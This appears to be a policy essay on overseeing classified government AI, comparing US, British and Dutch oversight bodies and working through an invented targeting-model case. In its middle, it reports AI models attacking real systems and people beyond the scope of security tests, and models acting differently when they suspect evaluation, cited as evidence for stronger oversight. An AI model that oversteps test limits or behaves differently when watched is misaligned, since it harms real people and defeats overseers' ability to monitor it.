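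Anyone with access could have checked the phone numbers on the NSA's alert list against the record of approved ones. Suppose the NSA instead used a model that scored every phone number for suspicion. An inspector could see that a Chicago florist scored 94 but might find no document explaining why. Perhaps the florist calls Yemen often, or perhaps the model has learned to treat Arabic names as suspicious. Outside researchers could investigate a public model by testing it on thousands of invented callers, but only the few people with clearances could test a secret one, and most of them would work for the NSA.

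The second box is partly open, because testers can measure how often a model makes mistakes without understanding how it works inside. A system that logs every request also leaves a better record than an analyst's hunch. People can't always explain their own judgments either, and nobody at the NSA fully understood the phone program, which used no modern AI. But tests catch only what testers think to look for, and someone independent has to be allowed to run them. Deeks's argument is strongest where secrecy prevents independent testing.

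The Anthropic cases suggest another way in which AI's opacity and government secrecy compound each other. When nobody can prove what a model will do, a court has more reason to accept an official's fear about it, and could for the same reason accept an official's assurance that a secret system is safe. Deeks hopes that less traditional checks, such as technology companies and foreign allies, can partly make up for the weakness of the usual ones. The exclusion of Anthropic and the supplier rules in NSPM-11 make it riskier for a company to act as a check.

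### Who can inspect classified AI

Inspectors general are best placed to examine classified AI programs. They have a right to their agency's records and could check its claims about a model against the test results, as Horowitz checked FISA applications against the FBI's files. But the heads of the Defense Department, the CIA and some other agencies can stop such an investigation on national-security grounds if they tell Congress. Inspectors general also lack job security. In January 2025, the same month he removed members of the Board, Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

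Congressional committees have the most power, because they control budgets and can change the law. The intelligence agencies must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and the armed services committees oversee the military. In practice, the committees depend on what the executive branch tells them. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, he notified several committees, as the 2010 law required, but Lin found that his letters did not describe what milder measures the Department had considered. Members who learn of a problem may be unable to discuss it publicly, as with the FISA Court's March 2026 opinion. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, often examines weapons programs, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits.

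Chief AI officers, lawyers and privacy officers inside the agencies see programs earliest and in the most detail, and can fix a flaw before anyone uses a system. But they report to the officials who want to use it. The presidential rules that gave them specific duties over high-impact AI also ended in June 2026.

The Board has the authority to examine an AI system that an agency uses against terrorism, but it can't open such a review while it has only one member. Even if it had a quorum, its main remit would exclude a model that picks targets in a conventional war, and probably the classified benchmark for commercial models.

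The FISA Court becomes involved when AI is used on data collected under its orders. If an FBI agent asked a model to summarize everything a foreign hacker's contacts in Denver had written, the judges might have to decide whether that was a US-person query, much as they did with the filter menu. They would first have to learn that the tool existed, and they will lose their yearly opportunity to ask about such tools unless Congress revives Section 702.

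The largest gap in oversight is for AI that uses no FISA data and isn't used for counterterrorism. If the NSA trained a model on messages it had gathered abroad under the executive order on foreign intelligence, no judge would review it. If the Pentagon used a model to choose bombing targets, only the inspector general and members of Congress would have a clear right to inspect it from outside the chain of command. The president can dismiss the inspector general, and members of Congress would first have to know that the model existed.

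## Whether an independent AI overseer could do better

Lawmakers and civil liberties lawyers proposed stronger oversight of government AI well before the Board lost its quorum. In 2021, House members introduced a bill that would have required the Board to continually review AI tools used in counterterrorism and given it access to information on how developers trained and tested them (LegiList, *AI in Counterterrorism Oversight Enhancement Act*). Congress never passed the bill. In May 2024, the Board asked for public comments on AI in counterterrorism, and EPIC (2024) replied that agencies should not use some technologies, such as facial recognition, for surveillance at all.

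The most detailed proposal is Faiza Patel's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published in Just Security during the Biden administration. Patel urges Congress either to widen the Board's remit or to create a new AI oversight authority, which would cover AI in every national security system. Agencies would have to tell the authority about each system they used or planned to use, and give it access to the models, underlying data and test results. Its members would all work full-time and could recommend that an agency stop using a system whose risks were too great.

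The Board was far too small for this work. In 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million, while the Justice Department's inspector general had $149 million. Patel's proposed authority would see much more than the Board did. Like the Board, though, it could only make recommendations and would have to ask the Attorney General for subpoenas. The proposal also contains no protection against removal, since no president had yet dismissed a Board member when it was written. Britain and the Netherlands let independent overseers block surveillance before it starts.

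### What British and Dutch overseers can block

Britain has a "double lock" for its more intrusive surveillance powers. According to the UK government, a minister can't issue a warrant until an independent judicial commissioner approves it. The commissioners are serving or retired senior judges. Their office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), also inspects the agencies afterward. A panel of technology experts advises the commissioners and has joined inspections at MI5 and at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

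The commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, about 0.2 percent of the roughly 7,200 for which IPCO gives refusal figures (*Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024*, 2025). Eight of the 13 were for hacking particular devices. The commissioners refused none of the 80 warrants for intercepting, hacking or acquiring communications in bulk.

In the Netherlands, a minister approves the surveillance, and a three-member review board, the TIB, then decides whether the approval was lawful. Two members have long judicial experience, and the third is a technical expert. They ask whether the surveillance is necessary, proportionate and as narrowly aimed as possible, and whether a less intrusive method would work. Except in emergencies, the agency can't start without their consent. In 2025 they reviewed 4,615 requests and found 206 unlawful, or 4.5 percent.

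The Dutch refusal rate is more than twenty times the British one, but part of the difference comes from how the two bodies handle weak applications. The British commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases, and most of those ended in approval. The Dutch board more often refuses first, and the agencies later revised nearly 70 percent of the refused requests and won approval. Many refusals came from carelessness, such as missing information. The board links this partly to the civilian intelligence service's decision to do less legal checking of its own.

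The refusals that lasted are better evidence of independence. They came to 1.3 percent of all requests, about one a week. Some involved people who posed no threat but might have had information about someone who did. The board allows such surveillance in some circumstances, but not on the scale the agencies wanted.

One refusal also shows the value of independent technical knowledge. The Dutch military intelligence service asked for permission to hack a target but did not describe the technical risks. The board knew from its own work that such risks existed, and it refused because neither the minister nor its members could judge the operation without a description of them. FISA Court judges have rarely been able to notice such an omission.

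The Dutch board also makes mistakes. Since July 2024, ministers have been able to appeal some of its rulings to the country's highest administrative court. In May 2025 that court annulled a refusal because the board had misunderstood how broadly the minister wanted to use the power and how the service would reduce the data it collected. An overseer that can refuse requests needs someone to correct it, but the board reports that it now writes much longer rulings because of the appeals, and that some operations take longer as a result.

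### Seeing the system instead of a description of it

An AI overseer could examine the model itself and so depend less on written descriptions than the FISA Court does. It would need a copy of the exact version in use and automatic logs of each request, the model's answer and what the analyst did next.

There is good reason to think an independent AI overseer could do better, because investigators can copy software, search its logs and run it again, which they can't do with an FBI agent's judgment. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts. Staff discovered the gap while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation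 group, and then found a fourth incident. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

No team of human inspectors could read that much. The episode also suggests that a company searches its own records better when an outsider will read them, because staff found the missing transcripts only when they had to hand over the records.

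Retesting can work too. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a security test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

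But a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models now often suspect they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will act in real use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often its latest model treats a situation as a test but hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behavior. An overseer should therefore give more weight to logs of real use than to staged tests.

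Logs help only if they exist and the overseer can get them. British agencies may now search some datasets that other organizations hold. IPCO warns that auditing these searches may be technically impossible, or undesirable because the agencies don't want to leave a trail showing whom they are investigating. A secret AI system that searched outside databases could also leave its overseer without logs.

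Officials may also refuse to show an overseer documents. After an inspection in November 2023, the British Foreign Office would not show the commissioner documents that its own applications had cited, and the foreign secretary ruled that they were outside the commissioner's remit. No public authority had refused him a document before. He got them in September 2024, after a new foreign secretary had taken office and the commissioner had formally demanded them under his power to compel disclosure. The Board has no comparable power over an agency head who withholds a file.

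Access that a company grants voluntarily is weaker still. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claims for METR using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Anyone working on those terms depends on the company's account much as Judge Walton depended on the NSA's.

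### Proving a fact without revealing a secret

Cryptography could let an agency prove some facts about a model to people who aren't allowed to see it. Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), before Felten joined the Board.

The agency would first calculate a short digital fingerprint of the model and deposit it with a court. The fingerprint would not reveal how the model works, but any change to the model would change the fingerprint. If the model later gave a traveler a risk score of 94 and he challenged it, the agency could produce a "zero-knowledge proof", a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. The proof would show that the score came from the model with the deposited fingerprint, not from one substituted later.

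This would have exposed some kinds of false statement, but not most of those in the FISA Court's history. A proof can establish that a model made a calculation correctly, but not that the traveler's file was accurate, that the agency reported every model it used, or that using the score was lawful. Such proofs also take far more computing than running the model, so they are impractical for many uses of the largest models. An examiner with a clearance could instead compare fingerprints and rerun the model. The proofs would be most useful for convincing outsiders, such as a judge in an ordinary court or a foreign ally, that the examiner had tested the right system.

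### Someone whose job is to object

The FISA Court's outside lawyers can challenge the government's legal reasoning but rarely its facts, and a judge decides whether to appoint them. Patel's authority could set up a committee of outside technical experts, and the British commissioners already have a technology panel. Both groups would advise the overseer rather than argue against the agency.

A stronger design would add a permanent team of cleared lawyers and engineers who had to argue against each high-risk system. They would receive the same copy of the model as the overseer, could question the people who built it, and could appeal if they lost. They might then find problems that a lawyer who saw only the agency's brief would have no reason to ask about. For example, a translation model that an agency claimed was 97 percent accurate might be 99 percent accurate in Russian but 70 percent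 accurate in a dialect that most of the targets spoke.

Staffing such a team would be hard. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them, and government pay is low by comparison. Patel suggests special salaries, which the government already allows for some technical jobs. But recognizing the problem doesn't guarantee money to solve it. In Britain, Sir Brian Leveson, who heads IPCO, said in its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report* (2025) that overseeing AI demands greater technical expertise. But the British government cut IPCO's budget by about 4 percent for 2025–26, to £15.3 million, and the office had already reduced its commissioners from 15 to 13.

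Now that the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, an AI supplier that depends on government contracts has reason to worry about lending engineers to a team that criticizes a government program. Its competitors' engineers might be willing to help, but they would have their own reasons to find fault. University researchers are more independent, but few have worked on models this large.

AI could do some of the reading, as Claude did in Anthropic's search. But a company's model may share the blind spots of the one it is checking, so an overseer would need models from more than one supplier and would need people to check a sample of the results. The American and British overseers have been slow to try AI. PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Board used none of the kinds of AI that federal policy covers and would reconsider once it had a quorum. IPCO began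 exploring AI tools for its own work only in late 2024.

### Who could order a pause

The Board's advice has sometimes been influential, but the NSA kept collecting phone records for twenty-two months after the Board called the program unlawful. An AI overseer with the power to pause a system could stop the use of a faulty model much sooner.

Approval before first use would not be enough, because developers change models often. An agency could win approval for a careful version in March and be running a very different one by June. A temporary Dutch law of 2024 offers a better approach. For some operations, it replaced the TIB's advance review with binding supervision by another body, the CTIVD, during and after the operation. An AI overseer could approve a system, watch its logs and order a pause if the agency used the model for a new purpose or its errors passed an agreed limit.

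The Dutch rules also let a minister approve urgent surveillance orally, and the board reviews the approval afterward. If the board finds it unlawful, the agency must destroy everything it collected. Agencies used this procedure for only 2.9 percent of requests in 2025, and the board found four improper uses. An AI law could likewise let an agency head override a pause for a few days, as long as they gave Congress their reasons in writing.

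In the United States, the harder question is who could hold this power. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an executive official who could halt an agency's program would probably have to be removable at will. An official who answers to Congress could investigate, but in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive power to someone it can remove. These rulings leave roughly one arrangement that is both independent and able to halt a program. An office of Congress would examine the AI systems, and federal judges, whom no president can dismiss, would decide whether to pause them.

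Judges may not be able to take on all of this work. Laurence Silberman objected in 1978 that even the FISA Court stretched their role. Ruling on a model that selects people for surveillance is close to issuing a warrant, but ruling on one that picks bombing targets in a foreign war is much closer to commanding the military, and the courts would probably refuse to do it. For military AI, Congress may have to rely on investigation, publicity and its control of the budget.

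### Keeping the seats filled

The Board has lost its quorum through dismissals, resignations, expired terms and slow confirmations. A quorum rule usefully stops one or two members from acting for a whole board, but it also gives power to a president who dismisses members and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, to senators who withhold their consent to nominees.

An office inside Congress could avoid both problems. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, is a useful model because congressional leaders appoint its director without a presidential nomination. For an AI overseer, each party's leaders in Congress could choose one of two co-directors. Either co-director could open an inquiry or publish a dissent, and each would have a deputy who took over automatically if the post fell vacant. FISA Court seats are easy to fill because they need no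 new Senate vote.

This arrangement would prevent a president from silencing the office through dismissals, but it would make the overseer dependent on Congress. A majority that supported a program could cut the office's budget or choose a director who asked few questions. The executive branch would still grant the staff their clearances, and intelligence agencies might resist them as they have resisted the Government Accountability Office. A law that settled these points would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

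### Publishing unless a judge agrees to secrecy

Patel would require the authority she proposes to seek declassification of its reports and challenge excessive secrecy, because members of the Board split over its failure to do so for the NSA's XKEYSCORE system. This would be an improvement, but the agencies would still decide what to declassify. They could also delay, as the executive branch did when it missed the September 2026 deadline for releasing the FISA Court's latest opinion.

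A stronger rule would set a publication date for every report and require the agency to persuade a judge that each passage it wants to withhold should stay secret. To give agencies a reason to finish their reviews on time, Congress could also suspend permission to use a system if the government neither published the report nor got a judge's ruling by that date.

Disclosure is more dangerous for AI than for most legal rulings. If a report revealed that a model misses people who write in short messages, terrorists would write short messages. The overseer could instead publish how many people the model had flagged, how often it was wrong and whether the agency had broken its rules, and leave out details that would help someone evade the model. Classified details could go to the intelligence committees. The Dutch board does something similar, adding to its yearly report a secret annex that only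 parliament's intelligence committee may read. The British report for 2024 needed no secret supplement, but it was published nearly five months after it was delivered to the prime minister.

### Leaks, delays and democratic control

If an overseer held copies of classified models, spies would have another place to steal them from. Even MI5 and GCHQ were each unable to find a considerable number of portable devices that might have held secret data when IPCO asked them to check in 2023, though most had encryption or a PIN. It would be safest for the overseer's staff to test models on the agency's computers and keep only the fingerprints and results. The staff would have to control those computers during the tests, or they would again be trusting the agency's account.

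Officials worry most about delay when they think about rivals. AISI found that recent open-weight models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A six-month review could therefore use up a government's whole technical lead.

A review can be quick. The Dutch board decides about 96 percent of its cases within a week of the minister's approval. Testing a complex model would take longer than reading a surveillance request, but an agency could start with a limited trial while the overseer worked. A lead over China is also worth less if the model is unreliable, and outside testers may find a flaw before an enemy does. Rivalry with China is a much better reason to give the overseer strict deadlines than to have no overseer.

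The objection that a strong overseer would weaken democratic control is more serious. Voters can punish a president who fails to prevent an attack, but not a judge who paused a system that might have warned of it. A strong overseer might also become overly cautious to protect itself, since it would be blamed for approving a bad system but rarely for blocking a good one.

The overseer should decide only whether a system works as the agency claims and stays within the law. Elected officials should choose what the agencies are trying to achieve and how much risk is acceptable. Congress could change the law if it disliked the results.

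A Dutch government draft law, published for consultation in August 2026, would widen the intelligence services' powers. Ministers argue that the services must act faster against new threats from Russia and China, and the defense minister promised "robust" oversight, according to Nieuws.nl's *Yeşilgöz* (2026). The two existing overseers, the CTIVD and the TIB, warned in a joint response that the draft expands powers, including the use of AI, while reducing independent review or moving it to a later stage (CTIVD, 2026). A single new body would replace both, and they expect it to have too little money and staff, according to Dagblad010's *Forse kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026).

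This dispute weakens the claim that a strong overseer escapes democratic control, because an elected parliament can still reduce the overseer's powers. It also shows that binding powers do not last by themselves. The conflict continues in individual cases. On December 3, 2026, the letter *Mededeling vastgesteld bindend oordeel CTIVD en ingesteld beroep* (2026) notified the Dutch parliament of a binding CTIVD ruling and an appeal against it.

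### An invented case: a model that picks targets

Suppose an American intelligence agency builds a classified model called Harrier to find terrorists among the users of foreign phone and email accounts. Harrier processes data that the agency gathers abroad under the president's executive order on intelligence, and selects accounts for the agency to monitor closely.

Harrier scores a million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning attacks. It flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags 0.5 percent of everyone else, or about 5,000 people. Fewer than two in every hundred people it flags are planning an attack. The agency can still truthfully report that Harrier classifies 99.5 percent of accounts correctly, because it leaves nearly all the harmless ones unflagged. Some of the 5,000 have relatives in the United States, so the agency also collects Americans' messages.

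Under the arrangements of December 2026, the agency's own staff would test Harrier and its own lawyers would approve it. The FISA Court would have no part in the decision, because the model uses no data collected under FISA. The Board's remit covers counterterrorism, but its one remaining member can't open a review of Harrier. The intelligence committees might receive a briefing that includes the 99.5 percent figure. The inspector general could discover what that figure leaves out, if someone told him to look and neither the agency's head nor the president stopped him.

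The FBI might later ask to wiretap a flagged man's cousin in Ohio and write in its application that "analysis" had linked the family to terrorism. The judge would have no way to know that the analysis came from a model that is wrong about 98 percent of the people it flags.

Under the strongest design, the agency would have to notify the congressional office before using Harrier and deposit the model's fingerprint with the court. The office's engineers would ask how many of the people Harrier flags are real threats and learn that 90 in about 5,090 are. They would then test Harrier on pairs of invented people who differ in only one respect. In one pair, a man who changes his phone number every month scores 88, and an otherwise identical man who keeps his scores 31. Terrorists change numbers to avoid surveillance, but migrant workers do it to get cheaper calls in each country they pass through.

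The opposing team would ask a judge to forbid the system. The agency would reasonably answer that finding 90 real plotters justifies a lot of wasted effort. The judge might let the agency use Harrier to suggest names for three months, the usual length of a Dutch approval, if an analyst wrote down a separate reason before monitoring anyone. Congress would first have to give the court authority over this collection abroad, and the government would surely challenge that law.

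In the sixth week, the office sees in the logs that analysts are approving names in about ten seconds each and pasting in the same reason. It takes this to the judge, who stops new selections until the agency fixes the problem. The agency continues to monitor people for whom an analyst had found real evidence. The agency's head can override the order for a week if he tells Congress why. Three months later the public learns how many people Harrier flagged, how few were threats and why the judge intervened, but not that changing phone numbers raised the score.

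This is a clear improvement on what would happen today, but it has two important weaknesses. The agency might first learn of one of the 90 plotters during the pause, when it could not act on his name without an override. The process also begins only when the agency reports that Harrier exists. The office could search budgets and computing records for undeclared systems and protect employees who reported them, but a small program inside a large agency might still go unnoticed for years, as the NSA's faulty alert list did.
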